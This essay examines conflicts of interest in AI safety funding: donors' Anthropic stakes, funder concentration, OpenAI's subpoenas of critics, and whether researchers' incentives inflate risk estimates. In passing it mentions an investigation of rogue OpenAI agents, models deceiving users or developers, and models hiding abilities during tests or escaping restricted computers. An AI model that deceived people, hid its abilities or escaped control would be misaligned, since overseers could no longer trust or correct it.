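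Tallinn's record is more reassuring than the procedure. His published priorities, which include speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, would often hurt AI companies. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for starting security inspections between frontier AI companies, which could expose faults at Anthropic as easily as at its rivals. Some people who want to slow AI development suspect that donors' investments explain why their own projects go unfunded. SFF's support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop the development of more advanced AI, is evidence against this in Tallinn's case.

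Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it, a spokesperson told *The New York Times*. This removes the simplest conflict of interest, but they have not disclosed which nonprofit holds the shares, so outsiders cannot check whether it pays for work on AI policy.

Even a donor who gives away all their shares has a reason to want the share price to rise, because a higher price means more money for charity. For example, a law that cut Anthropic's value by 10 percent would reduce the value of the founders' pledges by about $12 billion, more than six times what private donors expect to commit to AI safety in 2026. A donor could sincerely oppose the law because of the good that $12 billion might do. Pledges to give away shares therefore replace a selfish conflict of interest with an unselfish one, which may be harder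 for the donor to notice.

Coefficient Giving has a better solution for its newer investments. It sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies whose work it wants to support. In October 2026 it said that by default it and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, would keep no stake in these companies. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which has no part in AI policy. Manifund, citing the malaria charity, reports that Coefficient Giving could invest several hundred million dollars this way by the end of 2027.

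If one of these companies fails because of a new law, the malaria charity loses money, but the people making AI policy grants do not. However, Coefficient Giving is also a major supporter of global health, so if gifts of shares let it give the charity less cash, it would still benefit indirectly when the shares rose. The policy also applies only "by default", which allows exceptions, and it covers companies that Coefficient Giving chooses to invest in, not the couple's earlier stake in Anthropic.

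The British foundation Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. This is the strictest rule, because it excludes most of the new wealth in Ransohoff's estimate. No single donor dominates Astralis's funds, so losing one would do limited damage. But the rule as Manifund describes it does not mention outside investors, who can have as much at stake as an employee. It also does not stop an institute that Astralis funds from taking money from AI companies.

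None of the other safeguards addresses a funder's wish to attract new donors. Coefficient Giving is looking for donors who can give more than $250,000 a year, and in October it appointed Joe Huston to expand its advisory service for major philanthropists. Anthropic's founders and staff are obvious candidates, and Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of the company's executives.

Berger told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said that Coefficient Giving does not have the same personal stake in the rivalry between the two companies. Anthropic does not control Coefficient Giving, but a funder that hopes to advise thousands of Anthropic's shareholders has a reason to avoid grants that would anger them, even if it owns no shares itself. An independent donor who paid specifically for criticism of Anthropic would protect against this better than another rule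 about shares.

### What happens if AI shares fall

The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises a different objection to the new money, which is that donors will have less to spend on examining AI companies if those companies lose value, possibly just when examination is most needed. Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR investigating the July 2026 incident. This kind of work could lose funding, although Redwood's grant came mainly from a Facebook fortune.

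The first part of the argument is clearly right. Anthropic's shares rose to $114.99 on their first day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Two trading days later, they closed at $87.64. Canelakes calculates that the Public Benefit Fund and the employees' matched pledges lost $12 billion in value between Thursday and Monday, which is again more than six times what the whole field expects from private donors in 2026.

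The new fortunes are also large enough to offer some protection against a crash. At the November price, Anthropic's founders, employees and fund have about $262 billion for charity. If the shares fell by 80 percent, they would have about $52 billion left. Spending 10 percent of that a year would still provide $5.2 billion, and a little over a third of that would pay for private AI safety funding at its 2026 level. Whether safety funding survives a crash therefore depends heavily on how much of their giving the donors devote to it, which they have not said.

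Whether scrutiny becomes more necessary when share prices fall depends on why they fall. After a serious accident, or if companies under pressure cut their safety teams, outside researchers would be badly needed. If share prices fell because AI had stopped improving, some of the dangers would become less urgent. A crash could also reduce funding for safety research from two sources at once, because the companies that pay for their own safety staff would be losing money at the same time as the donors.

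Donors could avoid most of this problem by selling shares soon after the restrictions end and setting the cash aside for safety grants. They would give up any later gains, but an institute cannot commit to five years of salaries with money that may lose half its value in a month. Grants that a donor has already paid are safer still. The FTX Future Fund could not pay grants it had promised after the fortune behind it disappeared.

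### Whether one large funder narrows the field

Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of private funding for AI safety, so its preferences can affect the field even if its staff never ask researchers to change their work. Researchers propose what they think it will support, and organisations that disagree with it may never grow large enough to be noticed. The institutes also have their own reasons to say that the field needs more money, so they are unlikely to criticise its main funder.

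The possible welfare of AI systems is one subject that lost support because of a donor's preference. In 2024 Good Ventures, a couple's foundation, withdrew from several areas, including this one, and researchers had to look for other donors. Longview Philanthropy ran a private fund for the subject, but the fund no longer has a working web page. The research continued, but the couple's decision made the subject harder to study.

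MIRI's history is more ambiguous. Open Philanthropy, its largest named donor, last gave it a major grant in 2020, before MIRI turned to campaigning against more advanced AI. The funder may have doubted that the campaign would work or disliked its aim. MIRI survived because it had other wealthy supporters. A newer group with the same views would have found it much harder to survive the loss of a $7.7 million grant.

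In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Ahmed and colleagues examined how people in the field come to share ideas. They studied four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities recruit people and produce knowledge at the same time, and that recruitment and knowledge production reinforce each other. Someone might discover the subject on a forum, follow advice from a nonprofit, win a prize, and then do research that attracts more newcomers. Ideas from effective altruism and the study of existential risk can spread this way into companies, universities, and government without much criticism from outsiders.

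Open Philanthropy had already partly answered this kind of criticism in 2023, when it held a competition for essays that might change its views about AI and awarded $225,000 in prizes. Several winners argued that its fears were exaggerated. One of them put the chance that AI systems would learn to deceive their developers by default at less than 1 percent. This is good evidence that its staff will pay for disagreement. But Open Philanthropy chose the questions and the judges, and Ahmed and colleagues think prize competitions are one of the ways the community sustains itself.

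Their study usefully describes how the field works, but it cannot show how much of the agreement comes from money. People who fear AI would probably have formed forums and shared ideas without a rich donor, as they did in MIRI's early years. The study also does not compare the field with another young science, where a few funders and professors may have just as much influence.

Donors' influence on technical research has limits, since most recent safety papers at leading conferences have no link to a known safety organisation or funder. The people who wrote them do not seem to need Coefficient Giving's approval. The risk of narrow thinking is much greater at nonprofits and in policy work, where fewer universities and companies offer other jobs.

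### Policy fellows and subpoenas

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI policy fellows in Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, where some worked on AI rules that Congress was considering. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that strict licensing would protect leading companies, including Anthropic, from smaller competitors.

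Horizon replied that its programme did not promote a particular policy agenda, and Open Philanthropy said it played no active part in running the fellowship. Two months later Politico found that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies were supporting a different group of AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific society. Fellows with outside salaries are common in Congress, which has little money to hire technical experts. A congressional office that refused all such help might end up relying on company lobbyists instead.

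These are reasonable answers to the charge that Open Philanthropy was directing the fellows, but they are less convincing on the concern about selection. A programme can leave its fellows free and still change the debate by choosing people who already think that catastrophic risk deserves more attention. Congress could better judge the advice if it paid for more experts itself, or if fellows came from programmes whose donors disagreed about AI.

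Companies can also use questions about donors against their critics. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating the groups, some of which had opposed its restructuring.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about a California AI safety law that Encode supported. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called The Midas Project, received a demand for information about its funding and its contacts with journalists and officials. Both groups said that Musk did not fund them.

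Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had supported Musk's side in court, which raised fair questions about openness, and that it was normal to ask who was behind an organisation that intervened in a case. But some people at OpenAI were uncomfortable with the subpoenas. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that saying so might put his career at risk.

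Kwon's explanation is a better reason to ask about Musk's money than to demand messages about a state law. Musk had funded at least one of the groups, the Future of Life Institute, so OpenAI had some reason to ask about his funding. But it could have asked each group for a list of payments from Musk without asking about its conversations with legislators and journalists. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford to send a few more subpoenas, while a nonprofit with a handful of staff may have to spend a large part of its year answering one.

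## When researchers ask for more money for their own field

Safety researchers, like donors, can gain from a particular view of AI. They influence how dangerous the public thinks AI is, and they can raise money more easily when the danger seems large. People tend to judge in their own favour, so researchers may overestimate the risk without meaning to. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how large any error is. If an estimate of 20 percent is too high, the true figure could be 15 percent or close to zero.

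In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning pioneer at Oregon State University, told VentureBeat that month that organisations warning of extinction get their money by convincing donors that the danger is real. He named the Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

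Dietterich did not question these organisations' sincerity. He added that researchers like him raise money too, by promising that better AI will help science, health care, the economy and defence. He thought that his own field had delivered concrete advances but that the warnings about extinction remained vague.

Dietterich's criticism fits MIRI, which has depended on donations since 2000, better than it fits the Future of Life Institute, which had little need to frighten new donors after Vitalik Buterin's gift in 2021. The institute had also funded Dietterich's own safety research, through one of the grants it awarded in 2015 with Elon Musk's money.

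### Lying, honest bias and selection

A field can exaggerate a danger without anybody in it lying, and the remedy depends on the cause.

If a researcher reports that an AI model tried to deceive its users but leaves out that the instructions practically told it to, the report is false. Employers can punish this, and other people can expose it if the researcher has to publish the instructions and the model's full answers. Dietterich did not accuse anybody of doing this.

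Honest bias is harder to catch. A researcher may run ten experiments, find one alarming result and sincerely believe it is the important one. Publishing the data for that experiment would not help much, because the bias came in when the researcher chose which result to emphasize. Writing down in advance which results would count as alarming, or letting somebody with nothing to gain interpret all ten, would help more.

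Selection can make a field's average estimate too high even if every member is honest and unbiased. In the example below, 1,000 AI researchers have each made their own estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and those with higher estimates are more likely to go into safety research. The numbers are invented.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Researchers | Share who enter the safety field | Number who enter |
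|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 0.5% | 4 |
| 10% | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| 30% | 50 | 50% | 25 |

The average estimate among all 1,000 people is 4.6 percent, but among the 44 who enter the field it is about 21 percent. Money does not cause this difference, so disclosing salaries and grants would not reveal it. The remedy is to ask people outside the field as well, but their average is not necessarily better, because the 25 most worried people may have thought about the question the longest.

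### Who asked for money and who would gain

The best-known request came in October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The journal *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The paper's authors included a Nobel laureate and three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize (Insurance Journal, 2023).

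Twenty-four of the 25 authors listed a university affiliation, and universities would compete for the public part of the money. Stuart Russell already led the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy had helped to start. But Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate, was in his late eighties and had little to gain. Several others had ties to companies that might have to pay. Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan joined it after the group had written the paper, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The paper discloses these positions, which make it hard to say whether the authors as a group stood to gain or lose.

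The figure of one third is less well supported than the general case for spending more. Bengio and colleagues say that a third would be comparable to spending on AI's capabilities, and that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. They give no calculation showing why a tenth would be too little or a half too much. Their list of eligible work is also broad, including reducing bias and making systems reliable in new situations, and companies already pay for some of this work. As a rough comparison, Anthropic estimated that safety used about 6 percent of its research computing during one week in July 2026, less than a fifth of the proposed share.

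Some of the same people also help decide what safety researchers should work on. Seven of the 14 members of the committee that steered the 2026 Singapore agenda by Bengio and colleagues had signed the one-third proposal. This overlap is unsurprising because there are few senior researchers to ask, but a government that consulted both documents would partly be hearing from the same people twice.

Later calls have come from people with more varied interests. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, proposed in 2026 that a minimum share of computing go to safety research. Safety teams at AI companies would benefit most, since their employers already have the computers.

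*专访张宏江* (程, 2026) is a September 2026 interview with Zhang Hongjiang, a technology investor and the founding chairman of a leading AI institute in Beijing. Zhang said that funding for safety research was far from sufficient. When he recalled a Berkeley professor asking a meeting in Oxford what share of research spending on nuclear power stations went to safety, the interviewer guessed 95 percent. That guess is a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on AI safety. Zhang's interests are mixed, because his former institute could receive safety grants, but his investments could lose value if safety rules slowed the industry.

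In July 2026, more than 1,100 company employees made a different request. They wanted an international framework that could deliberately slow the development of the most advanced AI (Hsiao, *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms to slow*, 2026). They worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and urged the American government to help develop the necessary technical and regulatory measures, according to Aletihad's *Over 1,000 AI workers urge safeguards to slow AI development* (2026). Some signatories might get research money to develop such measures, but many also own shares in their employers and could lose far more if governments used the measures.

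### Four replies

Safety researchers and their supporters usually answer the charge of self-interest in one of four ways.

Some point out that people warned about AI before there was any money in it. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an essay by an AI researcher, notes that Alan Turing expected machines to take control, decades before anyone could have earned a living by warning about it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) called for turning public concern about AI into public funding for research, when the whole field spent less than $2 million a year. Its author disclosed that a pension supported the work. These cases show that money did not create the worry. They are much weaker evidence about people who joined after 2020, when the field offered fellowships and careers. Even an early believer may find it harder to change their mind after hiring 20 people.

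A related reply is that safety researchers could earn more by building AI. This is true of many experienced engineers at nonprofits, given what the leading companies pay, so greed is unlikely to be their motive. It is less relevant to safety staff at those companies, who often earn about as much as their colleagues. The reply also leaves out rewards other than money, such as status and interesting work. And people who have given up a large salary for a cause have an extra motive to believe it is important.

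The third reply is that other scientists ask for money too, as Dietterich himself acknowledged. Companies do the same. DW reports that more than 100 of them, including OpenAI, Google and IBM, signed a letter that called for more resources for cyber defence and warned that time was short. Some of the signatories sell cyber defence, though the attacks they describe are real. Having a financial interest is therefore common, but AI safety gets unusually little feedback. Funders can see whether a medical AI system finds tumours. If no AI catastrophe happens, they cannot tell whether safety research prevented one or there was never going to be one.

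The last reply is right that having a stake in a claim does not make it false, but it does affect how much the claim should persuade someone who cannot check it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real, and a research team then reports evidence of it. Each of the three teams below would report the danger 80 percent of the time if it existed, but they differ in how often they would raise a false alarm.

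| Team | Chance of a false alarm | Reader's belief after the report |
|---|---|---|
| No stake in the answer | 20% | 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) = 31% |
| Some bias towards alarm | 40% | 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.36) = 18% |
| Equally likely to report danger either way | 80% | 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.72) = 10% |

The biased team's report still raises the reader's belief, though by less than an unbiased team's would. A reader can completely ignore a team's warning only if the team is equally likely to raise the alarm whether or not there is danger. Critics who dismiss every warning from a funded researcher are assuming that all funded researchers are like this, and they would need evidence for that.

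### Interests in playing the risk down

People who work at AI companies usually have a financial reason to say that AI is safe. But Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Such statements deserve extra weight when they could damage the speaker's employer. Nanda still has some self-interest, since his work would matter less if AI were harmless.

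Statements by chief executives are more ambiguous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. An executive who says this may be warning the public, but is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, suggested to VentureBeat in 2023 that fear of extinction could help large companies write the rules for everyone else. He pointed out that OpenAI could also threaten to leave the European Union if it faced too much regulation. A company's response to a specific rule that would cost it money is therefore better evidence than its chief executive's statements about extinction.

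MIRI's leaders make a similar point in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of their book about superintelligence. They grant that executives' motives reveal a little about how far to trust them, but argue that the companies routinely play the danger down. MIRI is one of the four organisations Dietterich named, so it has an interest here as well. But the public record supports at least part of its argument. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) describe a political fund meant to discourage politicians from regulating AI. It began with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That is nearly as much as McAleese's estimate of all funding for AI safety research in 2024, although by October 2026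 safety groups had become major political spenders too.

David Sacks, a technology investor who advised the White House on AI, claimed that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. The money is real, and it has certainly helped worried people be heard. But to show that it created the worry, Sacks would need to show that people who have never received any of it are not worried.

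### What other AI researchers think

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has collected the most evidence on this. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 percent or more.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported several objections to the AI Impacts survey. Some researchers suspected that AI Impacts' funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds had influenced the questions. Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions, some of which asked people to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. He said not every AI researcher accepts that assumption. Tim van Erven of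 the University of Amsterdam answered but regretted it because the questions did not explain how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that money for such work had been easy to find, so her team did not need to please anyone, and that much of the money went on paying respondents $50 each to get a more representative sample. This is a better answer to the charge of direct pressure than to a worry about selection. Funders who fear AI are more likely to pay for a survey about extinction, and they may choose to fund people who already find the question important.

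Her evidence about the respondents is much stronger. The 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95 percent of people who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Only about 10 percent said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median answer was still 5 percent.

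This result makes it very unlikely that safety enthusiasts produced the 5 percent figure. It also makes the figure less impressive, because people who have barely thought about a question can hardly answer it carefully. Dietterich made the same complaint when he said that most respondents were not doing a proper risk analysis.

The wording remains a problem, since worried and unworried respondents saw the same questions. Grace acknowledges that answers change with the framing, and that respondents may have meant disempowerment or some other disaster rather than extinction. She also discusses an experiment in which Karger and colleagues gave some people examples of very rare events and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace doubts that this explains her results,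 because somebody who thinks the risk is one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 percent than 5. That is a fair point, but an effect this large, even in a single experiment, is a good reason for AI Impacts to try the other format.

The survey is more reliable as evidence that the concern is widespread than as an estimate of the risk. Even if every researcher who did not reply thought the danger was negligible, about 1,390 published AI researchers would still put it at 5 percent or more. That is over twice the number of technical safety staff McAleese counted in 2025, so most of these researchers cannot have been protecting a job at a safety organisation.

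In a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared safety researchers directly with other experts. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
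| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Present methods can produce very advanced AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The gap on the first two statements is large. Bias among safety researchers could explain it, but so could worried people becoming safety researchers, and the survey cannot separate the two. Field found most of the safety researchers through one fellowship in Cambridge, which presumably attracts people who already think the risk is high. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so their column probably represents only seven people.

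The rows on which the groups nearly agree are more informative. Academics and industry staff thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and industry staff were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about the basic ideas of AI safety, and he concludes that better explanations would help. But people read more about subjects that worry them, so these experts may know less because they are less worried.

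Leaders of the safety field give much higher estimates of existential risk than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 people at an invitation-only summit on existential risk was a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Selection probably accounts for much of the difference, because the organisers invited people for their work on these risks. The two groups also answered different questions.

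The same 59 people leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI systems seizing power, which is the subject of much technical safety research. Only 15 percent named technical safety among the areas that most needed significantly more resources. These answers are hard to explain if they mainly wanted to enlarge the existing field. However, they preferred advocacy and policy, and some of them may have worked in those areas.

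### Competition with AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as discrimination and surveillance, have accused the safety field of taking money and attention away from them. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes this complaint and others, including that safety advocates have handled conflicts of interest badly while advising politicians. It also warns that the two camps are partly stereotypes and that many people belong to neither.

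*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, bases the complaint on scarcity. Governments can pass only so many laws, and academics can study only so many problems. Societies spend little on deflecting asteroids, although one could kill everybody, because more likely dangers need the money. The group would still fund some research on unlikely catastrophes and objects only to making extinction a global priority. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which could lose a great deal if governments took the risk of extinction seriously. The group's argument still deserves an answer, for the same reason Bengio's does.

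Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology also told VentureBeat that the people warning most loudly about extinction were already among the best funded, and could influence how governments and philanthropists spent their money. Sara Hooker, who led a nonprofit research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, said existential risk had been a fringe topic at a major conference that month, although the press treated it as the dominant view.

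Häggström (2024) explains in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the two fields would compete for money if they shared a fixed budget, but that warnings about extinction might make people care more about every harm from AI and so increase the budget for both. He says his sympathies are mostly with safety.

Häggström cites two early studies. Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the rest of 2023, after the burst of publicity about extinction that spring. In Friedrich's experiment, people who first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of dealing with ethical problems. Häggström notes that neither study is conclusive. ChatGPT had made the public more interested in AI in general, so ethics might have gained even more without the publicity about extinction.

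Grants from that period also show no decline. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms and the public interest. These figures end in 2023, though, and private giving to AI safety has grown greatly since.

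The amount of competition probably depends on whose money is involved. Moskovitz and Tallinn give to AI safety because they fear a catastrophe, and without that fear they would more likely have given to other causes than to research on biased algorithms. But when a science agency has a fixed budget for AI, or a legislature has time for only one AI law, a researcher who exaggerates the risk of extinction could take resources from somebody working on a harm that is already happening. The one-third proposal would reduce the conflict somewhat, because it covers ethical use and the reduction of bias.

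### Researchers who favour the work they enjoy

Some critics inside the field agree with safety researchers about how high the risk is, but suspect that a different bias keeps those researchers from choosing the best way to reduce it. Many safety researchers trained in machine learning and enjoy it, and they often conclude that the world needs more machine-learning research. A pause in AI development would take away their favourite work, so they have a reason to find arguments against one.

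A safety researcher at Google DeepMind objected that people who just wanted enjoyable machine-learning work could find it in many other places. He said that he and many of his colleagues regularly asked whether their projects reduced the risk. This is a good answer to the charge that they do not care, but a weaker one to the charge of bias, because people can care deeply about a problem and still overrate the solution that suits their skills.

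This kind of bias can also lower estimates of risk. Nobody needs a safety laboratory if the danger is close to zero, but if it is 90 percent, the sensible policy may be to stop building advanced AI, which would leave a laboratory that studies the latest models with little to do. A researcher who enjoys such work does best if the danger is serious but manageable. Dietterich's argument implies that researchers will exaggerate the risk, but this incentive may lead some to understate it, particularly if they work at an AI company.

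MIRI is a partial exception, because its staff had spent years on mathematical research before it turned to campaigning. But every organisation prefers some kinds of work, and a campaigning group has its own reasons to think the world needs campaigning. Funders could ask applicants what evidence would make them give up their approach, and consider the answer when the grant comes up for renewal.

### Ways to reduce the problem

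Disclosure is the easiest remedy. A call for funding could list its signatories' company positions and state which of them would be eligible for the money. Readers could then see that a professor close to retirement has less at stake than the director of a growing institute. But disclosure would do little about honest bias or selection, and readers would have to guess how much to discount each opinion.

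Outside review can correct particular mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute's report first presented as if it were the probability of the scenario. In November 2025 readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute rewrote the passage within days, while a journal might have taken months. These readers were unpaid, but a safety organisation that wanted tougher reviews could pay sceptics to look for errors before it published a report.

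Checking people's predictions can show whose judgement is reliable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts people made about that year's advances. Nobody could confirm a forecast of extinction, because no one would be left to do it. But researchers who expect a catastrophe can usually name events that should happen first, such as models hiding their abilities during tests or escaping from restricted computers without being told to. If they give dates and probabilities for these events, others can later check whether they were too alarmed or not alarmed enough.

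Funders with no stake in the answer are harder to find. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that even Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI, and governments want AI industries of their own. Dietterich told Scientific American that society should fund careful research on each risk and benefit instead of collecting guesses. A government or a foundation with no AI holdings could do this by hiring engineers and statisticians from outside the field for a fixed period and a fixed fee. They should have no prospect of a follow-up grant, which would give them a reason to find that the problem needs more study.
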